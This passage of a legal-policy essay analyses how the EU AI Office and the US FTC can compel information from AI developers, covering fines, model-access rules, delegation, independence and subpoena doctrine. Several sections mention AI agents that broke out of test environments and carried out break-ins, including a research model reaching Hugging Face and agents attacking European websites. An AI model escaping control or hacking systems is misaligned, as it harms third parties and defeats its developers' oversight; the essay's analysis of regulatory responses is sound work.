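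The Commission caused some confusion about whether its first requests were orders. It titled them "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and only a formal decision compels it to respond. Mondaq describes the same distinction for AI systems but not for models, where ignoring any request can bring a fine. A model developer that relied on the title and did not answer could therefore be fined. The Commission should make clear to companies whether a request is an order.

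### Inspections and fines

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office examine the model. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 outside experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. The Commission can then require access through the model's programming interface, or through deeper means such as the source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation.

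Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same cap applies to breaking the Act's safety rules, ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly and refusing access to a model. A developer therefore can't lower its maximum fine by hiding a breach.

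The European Commission sets the fine itself, whereas the FTC has to ask a judge to enforce its demands. A company that wants to contest the Commission's fine must go to the EU's courts. Because the Commission also asks the questions and decides whether the answers are good enough, a developer depends heavily on the procedure the Commission follows before it decides.

### The procedure the Commission wrote

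The Commission wrote most of that procedure. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes a March draft that covered access to source code, model weights and the computers that host them. The draft gave developers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings against them. Companies could comment, and CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for "significant improvements".

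The final text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which von der Leyen signed on 20 July. It raised the minimum to 21 days but still lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the ability to change a model's internal state while it runs. A committee of member states gave an opinion on the text, so national governments had some control over it. The regulation took effect on 10 August, two weeks before the first requests.

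Several rules limit the Commission. When choosing an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months, and the developer under evaluation can object to the choice. Once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, the developer can see the documents they are based on. Fines have a five-year time limit, which restarts with each new request, up to ten years in total.

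Another rule lets the Commission make a developer switch off the logs that would record what officials do with its model. This is reasonable because a company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them. But the logs might be the developer's only evidence if an official misused the access. A sealed log that only a court could open would keep the tests secret and preserve that evidence.

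The regulation's most far-reaching provision lets the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency, before opening formal proceedings, if the developer appears to have broken the Act. The regulation cites only two paragraphs of the Act as its specific authority, and both concern detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that these paragraphs don't authorize an emergency ban, because a ban is more than a detailed arrangement.

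Such an argument could rely on EU law's own version of the nondelegation doctrine, which requires the legislature to decide the "essential elements" of a policy itself. In 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled rules for patrols at sea because they let border guards stop and board ships, and only the legislature could grant powers that intrude so far on people's rights. A ban on selling a model is less intrusive than boarding a ship but costs far more than answering questions. The rules on access to models are less open to this argument, since the Act itself mentions source code and "appropriate technical means".

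### The requests of 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model earlier that year, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer. Both companies told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

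The power to compel information began on 2 August, and the first requests went out on Monday 24 August. Mätzler and Wright (2026) give that date in *AI Round-Up*, and it is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which broke the news that week. Mondaq dates the requests to Saturday 29 August, which is probably when Virkkunen wrote about them in a weekend LinkedIn post that Boursorama quotes.

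Some requests concerned safety and security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. Others concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen said that about ten companies received safety questions and about twenty received copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received copyright questions alone. Boursorama reports that the Commission gave a total of more than 30 companies across both groups, which is closer to Virkkunen's figures.

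The Commission did not publish the list, though Virkkunen later confirmed that it included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. According to Mondaq, the companies in the copyright group had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. That is a good way to choose, because an official could not have listed a company out of dislike if it had done either.

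Reports differ on when the Commission asked the later questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, and Bloomberg reports that the Commission contacted both companies about them that month. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that specific questions about the incidents had gone out "last Friday", 6 November.

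The most likely explanation is that the Commission asked more than once. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a speech Virkkunen gave in Dublin on 14 October about requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the speech is weak evidence of a new formal request in October. Officials may have contacted the companies informally that month and followed up in writing on 6 November. Virkkunen's date is the best date for the detailed questions, because she was speaking on the record about her own department, while Bloomberg's sources were anonymous.

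In those questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. It was therefore sensible to ask for a full count, which might prompt a search like the one in which Anthropic found its three incidents.

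The formal proceedings that the Commission planned for December could slip to January, Bloomberg reports. Opening them would not be a finding of guilt.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers therefore argue that it does not cover models still in testing, which would include OpenAI's unreleased research model. A Commission official told the outlet that the Act does not apply during testing, but applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

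The official's reading fits the wording poorly. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for others to use in the course of business. OpenAI didn't supply its research model to Hugging Face; the model escaped. The official's reading would also mean, oddly, that the Commission had no authority over a developer's precautions until they had failed.

The Act's research exemption doesn't cover testing "in real-world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test falls into this category once the model escapes onto real computers. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to collect data outside the laboratory. An escape is an accident, so this argument also stretches the text.

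The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources hint at this argument by suggesting that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI would reply that the article applies only to models on the market, and so does not cover a model it did not release.

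If a developer uses the same computers and security team for all its models, a failure in testing is also evidence about how well it protects the models it sells. The exemption covers only testing before release, so a developer could also lose it for a particular test if the model involved was already on sale. The Commission can't settle either point without knowing which models were involved and which computers they ran on.

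The Commission therefore has a stronger case for requesting records than for imposing a fine. It could reasonably argue, as the Labor Department did in *Endicott Johnson*, that it needs the records to find out whether the law applies, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that the Act clearly covers. A fine for the break-in itself would require the Court of Justice to accept one of the contested readings.

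A broad reading might help the Commission in this case but would weaken its democratic legitimacy. The legislators deliberately put a research exemption in the Act, and officials who interpreted the Act as if it had no such exemption would be overruling them. If Parliament and the Council want to cover dangerous tests of unreleased models, they can pass a short amendment. In 2026 they changed other parts of the Act within a few months.

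### How much an official may decide

The leading EU case on delegation is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had a scheme to keep down the price of scrap metal and left its day-to-day running to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a bill it received under the scheme. The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it could supervise, but not a wide discretion to make economic policy. It reasoned that delegating such discretion would transfer responsibility to people the treaty had not given it to.

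In 2012, Britain relied on *Meroni* to challenge the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA's) power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The Court rejected the challenge in 2014, partly because ESMA could act only if there was a cross-border threat to financial stability that national authorities had not dealt with, and any ban was temporary. The Court also distinguished ESMA, an EU agency created by the legislature, from the private bodies in *Meroni*.

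Neither case is much of an obstacle to the AI Office. The Office is a department of the Commission, so the Commission gives no power away by acting through it, and *Meroni* hardly applies. Even if it did, a request for documents under Article 91 is narrower than a ban on trading. A closer comparison is *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), in which a chemical company complained that a single commissioner had ordered an inspection of its premises on behalf of the whole Commission. The Court treated the order as a measure of management that one commissioner could take, because it only prepared for a decision by the full Commission.

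*Meroni* matters more for the outside experts who may evaluate models. They can run tests and report the results, but if the Commission adopted an expert's conclusion that a risk was unacceptable without making its own judgment, a private person would in effect be setting policy. The same concern arose in *Consumers' Research* about the private company that worked for the FCC. In both cases, officials need to understand the work well enough to be able to reject it.

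Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. McNeil reports that it was adding 38 people at the end of July, which would bring the total to roughly 180. That is probably enough to write good questions and read the answers of about ten leading developers, but it looks thin for testing their models in depth, since they release new ones every few months.

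The scientific panel can supply extra expertise, but politics affected who could sit on it. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, explains that member states secured national quotas through their power to approve the panel's rules. Every country was to have at least one expert, and 80% of the panel had to come from the EU and four neighbouring countries. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, would have preferred to choose members purely on expertise. The quotas make the panel more representative, but an expert on frontier models does not usefully represent a country's voters just by sharing their nationality.

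### Whether the AI Office should be more independent

The Commission is a political body that negotiates trade with the United States and promotes Europe's AI industry while it enforces the AI Act. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice explained why combining such roles can be a problem. Germany's states supervised the authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data, although an EU law required those authorities to act with "complete independence". Germany argued that democracy required officials to take instructions from a government that answered to parliament.

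The Court disagreed, reasoning that a state government might want to protect a company that was important to the local economy, or might want the data for itself. It held that an authority can be democratic without taking instructions if the legislature defines its powers, parliament can appoint its leaders and require reports from it, and judges can review its decisions. This is close to Majone's view of independent agencies.

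Germany's Constitutional Court was more grudging when it accepted the banking union in July 2019. Under that arrangement, the European Central Bank supervises the eurozone's largest banks and can demand information from them. The court treated the central bank's independence as a loss of democratic legitimacy that had to be justified and offset. It found that judicial review and the supervisors' duty to answer to the European Parliament and national parliaments offset the loss sufficiently. It also read the supervisors' powers narrowly.

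The two courts start from opposite positions, but the AI Office would pass either court's test of democracy because it isn't independent of elected politicians. That lack of independence is also its weakness, and it is what worried the Court of Justice in 2010. If the US government threatened tariffs on European cars unless the Commission dropped its questions to OpenAI, the officials handling the case would work for the institution negotiating over the tariffs. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions with Washington, though there is no public evidence that this has affected their timing.

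Parliament can supervise the Commission's use of these powers, but its tools are either mild or drastic. The staff figures became public because a Polish member, Piotr Müller, asked Virkkunen a written question. Committees can call her to explain herself, and Parliament can refuse to approve how the Commission has spent its budget. Parliament can also dismiss all 27 commissioners together, but it is very unlikely to do that over one unfair request to an AI company. Dismissal requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. Parliament has never dismissed a Commission this way, and an attempt in July 2025 failed by 360 votes to 175.

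Parliament also can't start the repeal of a power it regrets granting, because only the Commission can normally propose EU laws. A majority in the US Congress can at least vote on a bill to take power back from the FTC, though the president can veto it. The Commission's control over whether the legislature can reconsider the Commission's own power is a more serious democratic fault than the number of links in the chain.

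It would help if the AI Office's investigators were independent in individual cases, while Virkkunen and Parliament kept control of priorities and budgets. She could decide that dangerous capabilities deserve more attention than copyright, but could not order the office to stop questioning a particular company. This would address the concern about political favours, and the reporting duties that satisfied the German judges could apply here too.

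### Americans under orders from Brussels

Anthropic's staff in San Francisco did not vote for the European Parliament, and most of its owners couldn't have, so they can fairly ask why officials in Brussels should be able to demand the company's records. President Trump makes the harsher complaint that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* describes growing criticism from his administration in a summer when the Commission also announced an €890 million fine for Google.

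The AI Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. Mistral, in Paris, has the same duties as OpenAI, and Chinese companies received requests too. It is therefore hard to argue that the Act targets American companies, which get most of the attention because they make most of the leading models.

The usual defence of the EU's authority over AI developers is that they chose to enter its market. Nobody forced Anthropic to sell Claude in Europe, and a company that does so knows it will be subject to European law. Its position resembles that of Hume's foreigner, who accepts a country's laws by settling there, except that the company hasn't settled. It can also leave more easily than a resident can, since it could stop serving Europe without moving its staff. But it would lose access to some 450 million people, and the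 more a company would lose by refusing to enter a market, the less free its choice is.

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how a company can meet its duties on general-purpose models. Meta declined, as Tech Policy Press notes, so refusal was a real option. The signatures therefore come closer to meeting Simmons's conditions for consent than most votes do. But they show agreement to a way of following the law, not to the Commission's power to ask questions, which applies to Meta as well.

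The market argument is weaker when officials ask about a model the company has never sold. Selling one product in a country does not normally give that country's inspectors access to all the company's laboratories. For OpenAI's research model, the Commission needs to rely on what the model did to other people. Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris, and Punto Informatico reports that agents also attacked European websites.

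Courts have long accepted that a country may apply its law to conduct abroad because of the effects at home. In 1945 an American appeals court held that US competition law could cover agreements that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad, if the agreements were intended to affect US imports and did so. The Court of Justice accepted a similar test in its 2017 Intel judgment, for conduct with immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. So the United States can't easily object to the principle. But a model on the internet might affect anyone, and if every country could demand every developer's records on that ground, companies would face nearly 200 regulators. Requiring a substantial effect, or a strong reason to expect one, keeps the number down.

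The developers' best argument is that people who are subject to a rule deserve a say in it. In 2008, the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh applied this idea to borders, arguing that a state that uses force to keep foreigners out owes them a justification and a part in deciding its border policy, because it coerces them too. If he is right, people in California whom the Commission threatens with fines might deserve a part in making the AI Act. David Miller replied that closing a border is not coercion, because it only prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them other options.

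Miller's reply doesn't help the Commission much, because a request for information tells a company to do a particular thing and so is more coercive than a closed border. But the order binds a company, which has no claim to a vote. Its employees are under a lighter burden than Abizadeh's migrants, since the firm pays the fine and they can work elsewhere. The principle also favours Europeans. If Lazar is right that a company governs people when it decides what its chatbot will refuse, millions of Europeans live under rules that executives in San Francisco wrote without asking them.

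Foreign companies can have a say without having a vote. They could comment on the draft procedure through associations like CCIA Europe, and the time allowed to answer preliminary findings rose from 14 days to 21 after they commented. They can also object to an expert and sue in the EU's courts.

These arguments justify some of the November questions better than others. The Commission has a strong claim to know which incidents happened in Europe, because Europeans may have suffered the damage and they elected the legislators who set the Commission's task. Its claim to a worldwide count is weaker but still reasonable, since a developer that loses control of its models in Ohio could also lose control of them in Lyon. It would have little claim to the full records of a test in California that harmed nobody outside the company and involved a model unconnected to anything sold in Europe.

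## What developers can refuse, and who decides

A developer that thinks US or EU authorities have demanded too much information can object, and if neither side gives way, a judge decides. American judges usually side with the agency, but they are much more skeptical when an official seems to be using a demand to punish someone for speaking.

### From the demand to the penalty

According to *Explaining civil investigative demand* (Rijo, 2026), a company that receives an FTC demand must first meet the agency's staff, within 14 days, and bring people who understand its records and data systems. Many disputes end at this meeting because the staff can drop a question or accept a sample of the documents.

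If talks fail, the company can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. The petition can't exceed 5,000 words, and the commissioners have 40 days to rule. Because the petition becomes public, a company that is about to sell shares may prefer to answer the demand rather than reveal it. The commissioners also rarely grant these petitions. In 2026 the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), which writes treatment guidelines for doctors, asked them to cancel a demand. Ferguson refused in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, when Meador was the only other commissioner.

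Skipping the petition is risky. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), two salt companies challenged an FTC order in court without first asking the agency to change it, and the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the order was too burdensome.

If a company disobeys a court order to hand over information, the judge can fine it for contempt and set the fine high enough to make it comply. The fixed penalty for ignoring a Section 6(b) order is much smaller, at about $700 a day in 2025, or roughly $255,000 a year. That is too little to make a frontier developer comply, so the government would need a court order to enforce these demands too.

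If a developer appeals against a fine from the European Commission, the EU's courts can increase the fine as well as cancel or reduce it. A developer can probably challenge a request for information before being fined only if the request counts as a binding decision, which is another reason for the Commission to stop calling its requests "simple".

### Holmes and the fishing expedition

In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the FTC wanted every letter and telegram the company had exchanged with its wholesale customers during 1921. The FTC had received complaints that the company was controlling resale prices, but claimed an unlimited right to search the papers for unfair practices.

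The Supreme Court refused the FTC's request. The statute gave the agency access to "documentary evidence", and Holmes read this to mean that it needed some ground for supposing that the papers contained evidence. He said only "the most explicit language" would persuade him that Congress had authorised fishing expeditions into private papers. He did not decide whether Congress could authorise them.

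Holmes's argument was partly about democracy. He thought a power to search through everything was too important for an agency to infer from general statutory language, so elected legislators had to grant it explicitly. The major questions doctrine now imposes a similar requirement on agencies that want to set policy for a whole industry.

The Supreme Court took an even stricter view in *Jones v. SEC* (1936), holding that an investigation without specified grounds was as objectionable as a search warrant without specific facts. It moved away from that view ten years later.

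### The modern test

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department wanted records from two newspaper companies to find out whether a law on wages and hours covered them and, if so, whether they were breaking it. The companies called this a fishing expedition, but the Supreme Court ordered them to comply. It held that an agency can demand records without a pending charge or the probable cause that police need for a warrant. A judge need only find that Congress authorised the investigation and had the power to do so, that the documents are relevant, and that the demand is specific and not excessive.

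The justices did not dispute Holmes's view about explicit language, and they found such language in the wage law, which let officials investigate any facts they considered necessary for finding violations. They also accepted that an intrusive inquiry could become so expensive that it "eats up men's substance", but thought a judge's supervision was enough protection. Justice Frank Murphy, the only dissenter, thought letting officials demand private papers on their own authority invited abuse.

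Under the usual form of the test, which comes from *Morton Salt*, a demand must be within the agency's authority, must not be too indefinite, and must seek reasonably relevant information. The FTC had told the salt companies to report how they were obeying an earlier order about their business practices, though it had no evidence that they were disobeying. Justice Robert Jackson was willing to assume that the FTC was fishing for violations, and said even "official curiosity" would be enough. He reasoned that courts may not look for evidence without a live dispute, but an agency is more like a grand jury, which can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

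Suppose a developer has advertised its safeguards, and the FTC demands its logs of every test in which a model reached the internet. A judge would almost certainly enforce the demand, because the logs could show whether the advertising was true. A demand for "all documents about safety" might be too indefinite to enforce if hundreds of people at the company work on the subject. A judge would reject a demand for the executives' voting records because they have nothing to do with consumer protection.

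European judges expect a clearer statement of purpose, at least in competition cases. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long and detailed set of questions to a cement maker because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. The investigation was more than two years old by then, so the Commission should have been able to say what it was looking for. An AI developer could make the same argument about a request under the AI Act, although the argument would be weak if the Commission had only just learned of an incident.

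### Whether a lenient test can repair a weak mandate

Judges use the American test to check a demand against the agency's mandate, so the test works best when the mandate is clear. The law in *Oklahoma Press* was about wages and hours, so a judge could easily have stopped officials from demanding the newspapers' unpublished stories. The ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers so much business conduct that few questions about an AI product fall clearly outside it. When Congress leaves a mandate this broad, judges have little basis under this test for blocking a demand.

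The relevance requirement has a similar weakness. Judges compare the demand with the subject of the investigation, which the FTC defines in its own resolution. If a resolution covers AI products and services in general, almost everything in a developer's files is relevant.

A stricter test would also have a drawback, because it would reward the companies that disclose least. If judges went back to Holmes's rule, the FTC could still question Anthropic about the three incidents the company found in July, because Anthropic's own report gives a reason to think that its files contain evidence. But the agency could not question a rival that had never looked for incidents, or had found some and kept quiet.

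That is a decisive reason for judges to stay lenient about evidence, but it doesn't strengthen the FTC's claim to democratic legitimacy, because a ruling that a demand is lawful doesn't give it voters' approval.

Judges could ask an agency to explain its demand better without asking for evidence of a violation. An agency that doesn't yet know whether a company broke the law can still say which conduct it is investigating and why that conduct falls within its mandate. American courts may be moving in this direction. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that in 2025 two appeal judges criticised the FTC for a demand that named neither the law nor the conduct at issue.

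### The cost of an answer

American courts rarely excuse a company from a demand for information because complying would be expensive. The company must usually show that compliance threatens to seriously disrupt its business, which is hard for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Mondaq describes FTC instructions for companies that use AI or similar software to pick out the documents a demand covers. The software must find at least 75% of the relevant documents (recall), and at least 75% of what it selects must be relevant (precision). A developer with 100,000 relevant documents must therefore find at least 75,000. If it finds exactly that many, it can also hand over up to 25,000 irrelevant ones.

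The company may not remove those extra documents by hand, except to protect privileged or sensitive personal information. The FTC could therefore receive thousands of documents on matters it never asked about. A company can negotiate, and it is unclear whether a judge would insist on the figures if the company had searched in some other reasonable way.

### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give evidence that could help convict them of a crime, but companies have no such right. In *Oklahoma Press* the Supreme Court treated this as settled, and added that an officer who holds a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate the officer.

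An engineer whom the FTC questions under oath can refuse to answer if she fears prosecution over a test that got out of control, unless the government gives her immunity. Her employer can't use her privilege against self-incrimination to avoid answering. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Kordel* (1970) that a company must find someone who can answer its written questions without risking self-incrimination. The FTC may still miss something important if the engineer stays silent and is the only person who remembers why the team ignored a warning, and nobody wrote the reason down.

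The EU gives companies a little more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission had questioned a French chemical company about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and documents, even damaging ones, but need not give answers that amount to admitting the offence. The General Court applied the rule in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* (2001), striking out questions that asked a steel company to describe the purpose of certain meetings. In *SGL Carbon* (2006), the Court of Justice confirmed that the protection does not cover existing documents.

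If the same rule applies to the AI Act, which seems likely, the Commission may ask OpenAI when its model left the test environment and which safeguards were running, but may not ask OpenAI to agree that it failed to reduce a systemic risk. This limit hinders the Commission little because it mostly needs the facts.

In the EU, individuals have a stronger right than companies to refuse to answer a regulator's questions. An Italian regulator fined a man, identified as DB, for not answering its questions about insider dealing. Ruling on his case in 2021, the Court of Justice held that authorities may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could expose him to a criminal penalty, or to an administrative penalty harsh enough to count as criminal.

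It makes sense for the privilege against self-incrimination to treat companies and people differently. The privilege spares a person the cruelty of having to help convict herself, and a company can't suffer in that way. A company with the same right could also withhold nearly everything a regulator would want to see.

### Trade secrets

A developer can't refuse an FTC demand on the ground that the answer contains a trade secret. The law requires the agency to keep the material confidential, although the agency may share it with congressional committees and other law enforcers. A developer can sometimes claim compensation if the government later reveals the secret.

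The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on the safety of its pesticides before it could sell them. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed protection for any trade secrets in the data. Congress then allowed the agency to publish much of the data and use it to assess rival products.

The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without paying. Disclosing data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the government had promised to keep it confidential. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew the new terms and still chose to seek permission to sell pesticides. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

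A developer that gives an agency its test methods under a promise of confidentiality is in Monsanto's position before 1978. Congress could break the promise but might have to compensate the developer. Letting only the agency see a trade secret harms the developer much less than publishing it, because the secret loses its value once rivals know it.

That difference matters in xAI's challenge to a California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish information about their training data. The company sued in December 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, it claims that the law takes its property, forces it to speak and is too vague. The law covers systems released since January 2022, so xAI can argue that it collected some of its data before it had notice of the disclosure requirement. Selling a chatbot looks more like selling raisins than selling pesticides, so xAI can also cite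 a 2015 case about raisins, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat selling ordinary goods as a special benefit that a government may grant on condition that the seller gives up property.

But xAI first has to show that the law would reveal a secret. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve topics. A developer can probably say roughly where its data came from without telling rivals how it filtered or combined the data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from a group that supports the law, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. That is some evidence that developers can bear the burden, though these companies' secrets may differ from xAI's.

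On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and CAIDP expected a ruling before the end of the year.

### Telling a regulator and telling the public

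xAI's free speech claim relies on the idea that the government usually can't make people say things. The Ninth Circuit applied that idea to a different California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The law made large social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about posts in each category. California would then publish the reports. The judges held that this probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to state their views on bitterly disputed subjects. In a settlement in February 2025, California agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

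Training data is a better subject for compulsory publication, because whether a dataset includes personal information is a question of fact, while whether a post counts as extremism is often a matter of opinion. Courts are usually more willing to let governments make companies disclose plain facts about a product. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief the free speech organisation filed in July, argues that such laws can break companies' control over information about how their systems work.

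The safety plans that California and New York make developers publish fall somewhere between these cases. A description of the tests a company runs is factual. A company's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is more contestable, and a developer that objected to publishing it could make good use of *X Corp.*

If a regulator keeps a company's answer confidential, most of the objection to compelled speech disappears, because the company doesn't have to address the public. But confidentiality doesn't solve every First Amendment problem. For example, a person may stop donating to a cause if an official who dislikes the cause can obtain her name, even if he promises not to share it.

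The Supreme Court considered an attorney general's promise of confidentiality in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a Christian group that runs five pregnancy centres and opposes abortion, seeking information that included details about its donors. He had received no complaints from the public about the group. McDonnell (2026), writing for an anti-abortion organisation that supported the group in court, says the attorney general promised not to publish the donors' names.

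All nine justices agreed that the demand was already harming the group. Gorsuch asked whether it would have helped Alabama in the 1950s if its attorney general had promised to keep the NAACP's membership list to himself. The NAACP's members had good reason to fear him as well as the public. Such promises are also hard to trust because states can release records by mistake, as California did when it put nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms on a public website.

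The attorney general had argued that the subpoena imposed no duty until a state court enforced it, so the group had nothing to sue about yet. The justices rejected this argument, so the group can now challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court's order. The law firm King & Spalding's note *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool for anyone who receives a civil investigative demand.

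That is a little optimistic for AI developers because, as the National Law Review points out, the Court decided only that the group could sue, not that the subpoena was invalid. The Court also distinguished an older case in which people had complained only of what might happen if a court later enforced a demand. An order for security logs deters nobody from joining or funding anything, so a developer would normally still have to wait before suing. But if a state demanded the names of people who helped a developer campaign against an AI bill, the developer could probably sue at once.

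### Demands that punish speech

A demand can satisfy the *Morton Salt* test and still be unconstitutional if an official sent it to retaliate against the target's speech. The target has to show that its speech was protected, that the demand would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was the reason for the demand. The agency can still win if it proves that it would have sent the demand anyway.

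Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors the press, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's social network were appearing next to white nationalist posts. In May 2025, as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts, the FTC demanded the group's budgets, its studies of advertising on social media, the data behind them, and many of its communications (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August, finding "a straightforward First Amendment violation" (ACLU of D.C., *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*).

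The FTC appealed and asked to enforce the demand in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit refused 2–1 in October. Judge Justin Walker dissented because he found the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel. The appeal ended without a final ruling. The FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026 under a settlement in which, according to Media Matters, it promised never to send a similar one.

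The WPATH case went the same way at first. The FTC said it was investigating misleading claims about treatments for children with gender dysphoria, and asked for all of WPATH's communications with outsiders about its treatment guidelines. On 7 May 2026 Judge James Boasberg blocked that demand and a similar one to the Endocrine Society, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026) reports. He found that retaliation was the likely motive. WPATH's leaders testified that they had already cut back educational programmes and changed how they wrote to each other, according to The Advocate.

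Motive is usually hard to prove, but Ferguson had stated his opinions openly. Techdirt's *FTC Sues Transgender Health Nonprofit* (2026), which is fiercely critical of the agency, reproduces part of a one-page pitch for the chairmanship in which he promised to act against transgender care. An official who disliked an AI company but kept quiet about it would be much harder to stop.

The FTC then withdrew the demand and, in June, joined several states in suing WPATH for deception in a federal court in Texas. WPATH asked Boasberg to stop the new case, but he refused on 10 July (Tushnet, 2026, *DDC won't protect World Professional Association for Transgender Health against FTC/WD Tex*). His earlier order covered only the withdrawn demand, not other ways of obtaining the same information. The FTC could therefore get many of the documents through the ordinary exchange of evidence in the Texas case.

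WPATH still gained something, because to bring a lawsuit the FTC has to identify particular statements and explain why they are false, and a judge can dismiss the case if the explanation is inadequate. The agency was still fighting a request for dismissal in August. Its *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that WPATH's statements are misleading commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect. But defending a lawsuit can cost far more than answering a demand, and a small organisation might regret not handing over the documents.

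OpenAI and Anthropic would find a retaliation claim difficult, because the summer's break-ins gave the FTC an ordinary reason to question them. A demand for Anthropic's correspondence with critics of the Defense Department would be much easier to challenge.

A claim that an inquiry is improperly motivated works better against agencies than against Congress, since judges don't examine legislators' motives for an inquiry. This difference has a democratic justification, because voters can remove a vindictive representative but not a vindictive commissioner. But elections offer a company little protection when the committee chair who opposes it holds a safe seat.

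### Whether judges make the problem worse

Voters can't remove federal judges. The Washington Legal Foundation's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin* (2025) treats that distance from voters as an advantage, though adding judges may seem odd if a long chain of delegation already makes the FTC's demands hard to justify. The brief urged the Supreme Court to let such cases go before "appointed, life-tenured federal judges", arguing that they would be more disinterested than a state's own institutions.

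Judges also hold a different kind of power from commissioners. A judge can enforce, narrow or refuse an order that an agency has sent, but she can't decide that OpenAI deserves an investigation and open one. Jackson wrote in *Morton Salt* that courts "are not expected to start wheels moving". When a judge refuses to enforce an order because the agency has gone beyond its statute, she is holding the agency to what elected legislators agreed.

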